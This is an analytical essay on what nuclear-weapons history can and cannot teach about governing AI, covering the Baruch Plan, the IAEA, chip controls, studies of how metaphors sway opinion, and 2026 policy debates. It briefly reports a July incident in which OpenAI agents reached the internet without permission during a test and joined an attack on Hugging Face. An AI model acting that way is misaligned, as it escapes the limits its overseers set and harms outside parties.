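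Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher by adding swift penalties for violators that the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. On 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead".

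The Soviet government wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and inspections later. Baruch's order put the first risk on the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme in return for an American promise. The Soviet order would have shifted that risk to the Americans, who would have lost their advantage before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Negotiations continued without success until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and ended the American monopoly.

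People who want international agreements on AI disagree about why the plan failed. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If sovereignty was the obstacle, an AI treaty should ask for less intrusive controls, but if it was unfairness, the leading country has to give something up early, however light the inspections are.

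Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more mixed lesson. They find that radical proposals can win broad support after a spectacular technological shock and during an international crisis. Governments in these years seriously discussed giving up a monopoly, but the support was fragile and sometimes cynical, and policy was closer to "muddling through" than to a grand strategy. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

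Self-acceleration would make it harder to settle who goes first. The American stockpile grew during the talks, but a 1949 bomb was still recognisably the same weapon as a 1946 bomb. At the recent pace, AI software would double in efficiency eight times during three years of talks, a 256-fold gain. A country with a lead would become less willing to give it up, and the draft agreement would describe systems that no longer mattered.

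### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the agency Baruch had proposed. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects plants to check that no one diverts material to weapons. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for very advanced AI, as did the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres.

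McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that about 25 years passed between the first bombs and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the weapons. They see no comparable shared interest in AI yet.

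Nuclear inspections worked as well as they did because inspectors had something to measure. The IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country needs for a first bomb. If material could be made into a bomb within weeks, the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month. Both numbers depend on physics and engineering that change slowly. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kilograms, and if AI research sped up, an inspection interval that was short enough one year could be too long the next.

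Fujimoto and Benz describe how measurement helped verify a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutrons without anyone opening the missile. Both governments could trust the reading. No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about a system's dangers that all other experts would accept.

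Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear verification. By Hatz's account, he argues that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level they have managed before if they focus on hardware and develop the methods early. Most of the works Hatz reviews that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement and the large role of private firms. Several propose combining functions from different bodies. For example, one body might assess risks, as the climate panel does, and another might inspect companies.

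### Chips and uranium

Chips are the obvious thing to inspect because training an advanced model takes large numbers of them, only a few firms can make them, and they are physical objects that have to be shipped. McNamara thinks governments could track them much as they track weapons-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero accept this similarity, though they otherwise consider the differences between AI and nuclear technology more important. Fewer countries have the chips to train leading models than have programmers who could write the software, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

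| | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone detect it from a distance? | Sometimes, from its radiation | Only through signs such as power use | No |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Amount needed for a dangerous use | Roughly fixed | Falls as software improves | One copy |
| Difference between civilian and dangerous forms | Degree of enrichment or separation | None | Often none |

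Klyman and Piliero give the most weight to the last row. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can allow one activity and forbid the other. AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

Self-acceleration matters most to the third row. At the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but poorer ore was too abundant for that control to last. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States also developed working centrifuges, which Ord estimates were about 50 times as efficient as wartime enrichment methods. A country could then enrich uranium with far less electricity and in a smaller building that was easier to hide. At the present pace, AI training would become 50 times as efficient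 in about two years. Automated research would shorten that time, and every gain would reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability.

A rule that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power would therefore cover less and less of what is dangerous. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but the rule would soon cover universities and small firms. Whoever controls the chips can't stop others from reaching last year's level, but can still affect who leads, because companies at the frontier use efficiency gains to build stronger models as well as cheaper ones.

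### Research without a test explosion

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan without announcing it. Within days an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and on 23 September President Truman told the public about the test. The Soviet leadership could hide its laboratories, but the dust revealed that it had built a working bomb.

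A company that automated its AI research would produce no such signal. Its staff could work in the same offices and run AI agents on the same computers as before. Counting chips would not reveal the change either, because a company can move them from serving customers to research without buying more. Outsiders learn how much of a company's research computing goes to AI agents only if the company publishes the figure, as OpenAI did.

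AI self-acceleration also has no natural date to detect, whereas a nuclear device either explodes or it doesn't. Anthropic rates the share of its research that its models lead as a percentage, and a treaty or deterrent threat could set its red line at any point on such a scale. A government that crossed the line could dispute the rating.

There may be other signs, similar to the missing names that alerted Soviet physicists in 1940. An AI company might stop releasing its best models, or stop hiring researchers while its results kept improving. But companies also do these things for commercial reasons, so the evidence would be weak. Inspectors with access to internal records would provide much stronger evidence. Nuclear practice transfers fairly well here, because the IAEA also relies on inspectors who visit sites, check records and compare them with what they measure.

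The lack of a visible explosion also matters for politics. Hiroshima proved that the bomb was possible, and the Soviet government expanded its programme at once. The bombing also made the danger visible to everyone, which Zaidi and Dafoe think helped make radical proposals for international control acceptable. They warn that a future technology may cause no visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. Automated research inside a company is an extreme case, since even its complete success might look from outside like another good product.

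### Does the comparison need a close likeness?

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched databases of academic journals, preprints and the web in English, and she followed up the references of the works she found. To be included, a work had to deal mainly with AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear case and make recommendations. She sorted the works by the problem they addressed:

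- the early years of a transformative technology, such as Szilard's campaign and the Baruch Plan
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model
- safety regulation within a country, based on the rules for nuclear power stations and other risky industries.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics, who often dismiss it because AI is so different, by pointing out that many authors use it in ways that don't require the two to be alike. Theories of deterrence and arms races give people precise terms, which help even when the conclusion is that AI works differently. History can also show what to avoid, and the lesson may simply be a difference between the two technologies, as when a study finds that IAEA-style inspection would miss software. The Acheson–Lilienthal report shows that a government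 once seriously offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, which makes bold ideas about AI easier to discuss.

Hatz's finding is persuasive evidence of what the comparison can do for a careful scholar, but weaker evidence of how often it misleads, because her method favours works that found the comparison useful. She excluded articles that discussed it without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and someone who thinks it worthless has little reason to write a long study of nuclear history. She also notes that the most relevant part of that history may change faster than researchers can publish. Early works in her review covered the 1940s, while many recent ones cover treaties and inspections.

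Other scholars think the comparison is harmful even as a starting point. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. In their view, trying to stop its spread would be impractical and would draw attention away from rules for particular uses.

The same objection is central to Su and Jia (2025), *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), an article in a Peking University journal. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe two mistakes. The first is to class AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive". The label means only that each was unlike the other technologies of its time, so the two need not resemble each other. The second is to treat the United States and China as a new version of the Cold War superpowers, although their economies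 depend on each other and many other countries and companies matter.

Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, such as which building contains hidden plutonium. With AI, neither the regulator nor the company can identify all the dangers in advance. Inspection helps find hidden plutonium, but unknown dangers require research and rules that can change quickly, so Su and Jia prefer flexible and varied forms of regulation to one central authority.

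The general-purpose objection is strong against any plan to stop the spread of AI, since the technology is already in offices and schools. It is much weaker against supervision of automated AI research at the frontier, which only a few companies with enormous data centres can carry out. In that respect, their work resembles a weapons programme more than it resembles electricity. Su and Jia's argument that AI thrives on openness also fits these companies poorly, since they keep their best models and methods to themselves. However, Klyman and Piliero observe that many models only one generation behind are free to download, so more organisations may become able to do such research.

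Su and Jia's warning about incentives applies even to narrow controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Governments that expect an AI treaty to follow this pattern have a reason to develop the technology quickly, so that they already have it when the rules are set.

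## What the comparisons do to public opinion and policy

Su and Jia's warning depends on governments acting on the comparisons they use. Officials may instead decide for other reasons and then pick a comparison to explain the decision. Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change ordinary readers' views, mostly about crime, and a political scientist has looked for a similar effect in the records of a president and his advisers.

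### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, was proposed by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The others proposed dealing with causes such as poverty and poor schooling.

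Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real virus or a real beast. Everyone wanted to trace the virus and stop it spreading, and everyone wanted to hunt the beast down and cage or kill it. The students seem to have carried these plans over to crime, much as Gentner's theory of analogy predicts.

A second experiment changed a single word in the first sentence and produced nearly the same gap. In a third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word. The gap disappeared, so exposure to the word alone was not enough to cause it. Two more experiments asked people which part of the problem they would investigate first. The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end, which suggests that it works by shaping how people organise the facts that follow. Few people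 noticed the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, only 3% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others named the crime statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. They objected that the original studies had no neutral version to show which metaphor, if either, had influenced people, so they added one that called crime a "problem". They also wrote a second set of texts without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus and might have reinforced the metaphor. The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement, or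 who wanted to investigate the police and prisons first.

| Experiment | Where people met the metaphor | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 1 | Throughout the report | 74% | 56% | – |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2 | One word, first sentence | 71% | 54% | – |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 3 | In a synonym task before the report | 64% | 65% | – |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 4 (what to investigate) | One word, first sentence | 40% | 22% | – |
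| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 5 (what to investigate) | One word, last sentence | 31% | 36% | – |
| Steen and colleagues, 4 | One word, first sentence | 53% | 55% | 56% |

The last row comes from 1,026 Americans who ranked five policies, and it counts each person's first choice. Steen and colleagues made this experiment large because their first three, with about 250 people each, had only a 27% to 28% chance of detecting a small effect. Reading about crime did increase people's preference for enforcement, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch sample and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one.

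Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that American opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier experiments, and that metaphors still had an effect in the newer ones. The fairest reading of the dispute is that a single metaphor sometimes shifts opinion, but not reliably, and that the 18-point gap of 2011 is probably near the top of the range of effects.

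Most people also already have views on crime, so experiments on it can't show how a comparison would affect readers who know nothing about automated AI research. Those readers might rely on the comparison more, or they might ignore it because they can't connect it to anything familiar.

Studies of public opinion on AI have addressed the question only indirectly. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed about 2,000 American adults and told all of them that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, others a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others an appeal to common humanity. The messages changed people's preferences little, although those who read the warning favoured cooperation with China over military investment, while the other groups supported the two about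 equally. Because the control group also read the words "arms race", the survey could not measure the phrase's effect. In a later project, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. "Tool", "brain" and "thief" were among the most common. People's metaphors correlated with how much they trusted AI, but this may be because people who distrust AI are more likely to call it a thief.

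### Korea and Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined why President Lyndon Johnson took the United States to war in Vietnam in 1965. Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler, to the Korean War, and to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong read declassified records and interviewed former officials, and he found that the advisers used these comparisons in private as well as in speeches. This counts against the sceptics' view that leaders decide first and then look for a precedent that will persuade the public.

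His better evidence is in the details of what Johnson chose. Munich and Korea both taught that a country should resist aggression early, so either could explain why Johnson fought, but only Korea explains how. In 1950 American troops drove the North Korean army back, kept going towards the Chinese border and brought China into the war. In 1965 Johnson could have bombed harder and called up the reserves, but he chose gradual bombing and a build-up of troops without the reserves, as an official with Korea in mind would. Korea may not be the whole explanation, because Johnson also had domestic reasons for restraint. He wanted Congress to pass his social programmes.

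George Ball, a senior State Department official, attacked the Korean comparison at the time. He pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and United Nations support, and that its enemy had openly crossed a border, none of which was true of South Vietnam. He thought the French defeat was the better guide. His colleagues were not persuaded, which suggests that listing the differences may not be enough to correct a bad analogy.

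Researchers can apply Khong's method to AI policy. A comparison probably shaped a decision if officials used it while they were still deciding, and if it explains some feature of the decision that ordinary motives do not. Officials' private records on AI are mostly still closed, so for now researchers have to rely mainly on the second condition.

### Analogies that become law

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, surveyed 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review. He argued that they can affect policy at several stages, from what engineers set out to build to how judges rule. Their influence is easiest to trace in court rulings, because judges write down their reasons and routinely compare new cases with old ones.

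The content of a law can also show which comparison shaped it. Hatz mentions that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law, although nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. Under the Act, companies that sell high-risk AI systems must have them assessed against set requirements and put the CE mark on them, the same mark that toys carry. A comparison with the atomic bomb or electricity would not have led lawmakers to the CE mark. By Khong's second condition, the comparison of AI with an ordinary product has shaped policy more clearly than any of the more dramatic ones.

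It also has a gap, because product law covers things that companies sell, and the Act largely exempts the research and testing a company does before a product goes on the market. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to develop the next one is mostly outside the situation lawmakers had in mind.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a more general complaint in his 2024 essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He accepted that analogies can help explain new ideas, but thought that people constantly mistake them for arguments and that speakers often intend this. His main examples were claims that AI systems could be like aliens, or could treat people the way people treat animals. In his view, these analogies show little more than that a disaster is logically possible, yet they leave listeners with a detailed picture of how AI will behave.

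His complaint applies well to some uses of the chain reaction analogy. People who hear that AI research is about to "go critical" will assume that somebody has calculated the critical point, but nobody has. The complaint applies less to Burtsev's reproduction number, because Burtsev has to justify his equations independently of the nuclear analogy.

### Extinction, nuclear war and a licence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Members of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation criticised the statement the following year in *Today's AI Threat*. Nuclear war does its damage suddenly, whereas they saw AI already harming society through disinformation, polarisation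 and fake media. They thought a better comparison was nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would disrupt the climate and then farming, in a chain of effects that is hard to predict. They also warned that treating AI like a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race.

The criticism goes beyond what the sentence claims. The sentence ranks priorities, which is a claim about stakes, and it also names pandemics, which spread gradually. CISAC's alternative, nuclear winter, is also limited, because it fits slow damage to public life better than a research loop that might compress years of progress into months.

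The statement did reach at least one government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Its mention of nuclear war had helped to put the subject on her agenda, but she suggested an international panel for AI like the one that assesses climate science.

A different nuclear comparison came up in the American Senate that same May. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, recounts how Senator Peter Welch, picking up a remark by Senator Lindsey Graham, argued that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI systems should need one too, with independent tests. Sam Altman, who was testifying for the industry, accepted the proposal and said, "I think it’s a great analogy." Congress did not create the licence. Kamel distinguishes this practical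 use of nuclear history from the idea of a "defining moment" for humanity, which he fears encourages governments to treat AI mainly as a security contest.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites this recommendation as an example of how the comparison to nuclear weapons has, in her view, prevailed over all others. In another example, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, the site of the wartime uranium factories.

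In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission that invoked the urgency and ambition of the Manhattan Project. It instructed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that scientists could use AI for research. The commission had wanted the government to race to a new kind of AI, whereas the Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to other sciences. Companies supply part of the computing power, worth $2.4 billion according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that would like the mission to cure cancer before Trump leaves office.

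The phrase therefore looks like a slogan. The Genesis Mission can be understood without reference to the Manhattan Project, although some of the laboratories involved, including Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, began as parts of that project. An energy secretary standing at Oak Ridge could easily think of the atomic bomb without having a theory of AI. The phrase can still have consequences abroad, because officials in Beijing cannot easily tell a slogan from a plan, and the commission's words described a plan to get there first.

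The economic historian Adam Tooze, in a 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, objects that the comparison makes the present look better than it is. He thinks the White House uses it to create urgency and drama while also reassuring people, since everyone knows that the original project succeeded under government control. The AI race, by contrast, began in private companies and follows the logic of search engines and advertising. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison usefully draws attention to how much power a few individuals hold. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise decide when to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But she notes that, unlike in a nuclear launch, the harm would come later, when other people misused the model.

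Other writers have drawn opposite lessons from the same project. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence, and so how much responsibility, scientists have. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why its makers carried on despite knowing the danger. He concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons. So writers have used the comparison to argue for a crash programme, to urge scientists to refuse, and to predict that refusal will fail. People may choose the lesson before they make the comparison, as the sceptics said about Vietnam.

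### Explosion, race and pace

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the argument turned to self-improvement. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission during a test, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on their speed, and international cooperation. According to Townhall, Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, backed him within days.

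The word "pace" implies that the companies, like runners, control their speed and can agree on it. That makes it a milder request than a pause, but such an agreement raises a legal problem because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The companies asked for an exemption, which the Townhall column calls "dubious".

Trump has mostly talked about leading. In a race, whoever slows down loses, so the obvious remedy is to run faster and hold rivals back. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States was proud to lead the world and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added that people had to be careful with it. The race comparison can also support the opposite policy, if the danger comes from the racing. Hatz describes a model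 by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner. She also finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is not one weapon, and keep it for military uses.

An explosion allows no time to react, so any remedy has to be in place before it starts. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) and *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) both quoted the same sentence from a paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Chan and colleagues asked for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators, safety requirements for tests of powerful systems and ways to pause some kinds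 of AI work. They stressed that an explosion was far from certain. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress only doubled in speed. Only having a way to pause ready in advance depends much on the idea that events could move too fast for a government to respond.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who led a 2023 call for a pause, compared the companies to a driver who floors the accelerator on a motorway with closed eyes, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* By that comparison, the first need is to see better, which in AI research means better measurement. The Townhall column argues for changing the direction of AI development instead of its speed. It cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run their systems for users, and proposes that each commit at least 75% to this. Mark Zuckerberg,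 the head of Meta, had made a similar argument.

A quota of this kind would be easier to check than a limit on how much research AI does. But it limits only the share of computing power that goes to research and training, so the amount can still grow. If a company cuts that share from 60% to 25%, it will be using as much computing power for research and training as before once its total has grown 2.4-fold. Several of the companies have been increasing their total by more than that every two years.

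Readers understood even the name of the process in different ways. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. After looking at Anthropic's charts, he called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity." The computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that researchers had for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. The two men agree about most of the facts, but Aguirre uses the term in its narrow sense and Thickstun in its broad one.

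### What the governments did

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to outside scrutiny of their work but not to slow down. The "explosion" warning in the paper by Chan and colleagues can hardly have produced the accord, because the paper had appeared only the day before. Amodei's essay is a more likely influence, because it came 17 days earlier and asked for outside evaluators. By the time of the signing, Altman had promised that OpenAI would accept them too. The accord adopted the one proposal in the essay that a government intent on winning a race could also accept. This is good evidence that the proposal influenced the accord, but much weaker evidence that the word "pace" did.

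The public was much more willing than the White House to restrict AI. The Townhall column cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and another in which 63% thought it could destroy humanity. Neither result shows that historical comparisons made people afraid. Respondents had just seen two months of news about OpenAI's agents, and Steen and colleagues' crime experiments suggest that reading about a threat can change people's views regardless of what the writer compares it with.

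Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that the Chinese and American governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Chinese officials called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas most researchers mean a system far beyond human ability, so someone who knew only the name might think the two countries were negotiating over self-improving machines.

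Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out more modest aims before the November summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the prevention of misunderstandings, shared practices for testing advanced models, human control and a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that the two sides want to compare how they evaluate models before release. After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that the written statements from the talks did not include this.

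These measures look familiar from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. By Khong's test, the warning channel is the best candidate for an AI policy shaped by nuclear precedent, because it is a specific feature of the agreement that the commercial rivalry between the United States and China does not explain. But diplomats would probably think of a hotline for any technology that could cause a dangerous misunderstanding, even if they didn't believe that AI resembles a bomb.

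The argument continued after the summit. On 22 November, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, rejected any "handover" of society to AI and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Twenty months earlier, Wang had helped write the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relied on threats between governments. "Handover" instead suggests people giving power away, and those who can refuse to do so are mostly his own colleagues and competitors. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, saying that it could not wait until 2027.

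### Who gains from a dramatic comparison?

Many people suspect that AI companies like these comparisons because they are good for business. On 5 June 2026 Anthropic asked that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The company was then ahead of its competitors and preparing one of the largest stock-market launches in history. Hindustan Times asks what market leader would not want its rivals to stop trying to catch up. Comparisons with explosions and bombs can also flatter a company's product, since a technology that might rival the atomic bomb sounds like a good investment. They also strengthen the case for strict rules, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one.

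Tooze's objection to the Manhattan Project comparison applies here too. Groves's factories had no shareholders, so comparing a company with Los Alamos may make it look more like a national mission and less like a business.

The same Hindustan Times article replies that Anthropic's leaders have worried about out-of-control AI for years and seem sincere. They could be both sincere and self-interested, though, and outsiders can't measure either. Outsiders can more easily see what a company gives up. Asking for the option to pause requires no sacrifice until somebody uses it. Letting evaluators in means giving up some secrecy and staff time. Halting work is a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models in September, as Stan reports. However, it did so after its own agents had misbehaved, so the pause shows that OpenAI was willing to make a sacrifice under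 pressure but is little evidence of what it would have done without the incidents.

The charge also fits some of the people involved badly. The employees who signed the letter often own company shares, which could lose value in a slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the September paper, do not work for an AI company that would profit from their warning. The others wrote in a personal capacity, although OpenAI's chief scientist can hardly set his employer's interests aside entirely. People who play down the danger have interests as well. Zuckerberg's preference for serving users over self-improvement suits a company that earns its money from billions of users.

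A motive for making a claim also doesn't settle whether it is true. Anthropic would gain if investors believed its models were speeding up research, but METR's outside estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up still supports the claim. How far outsiders can trust such an estimate depends on what the company lets the evaluator see and publish, and Anthropic censored much of METR's report.
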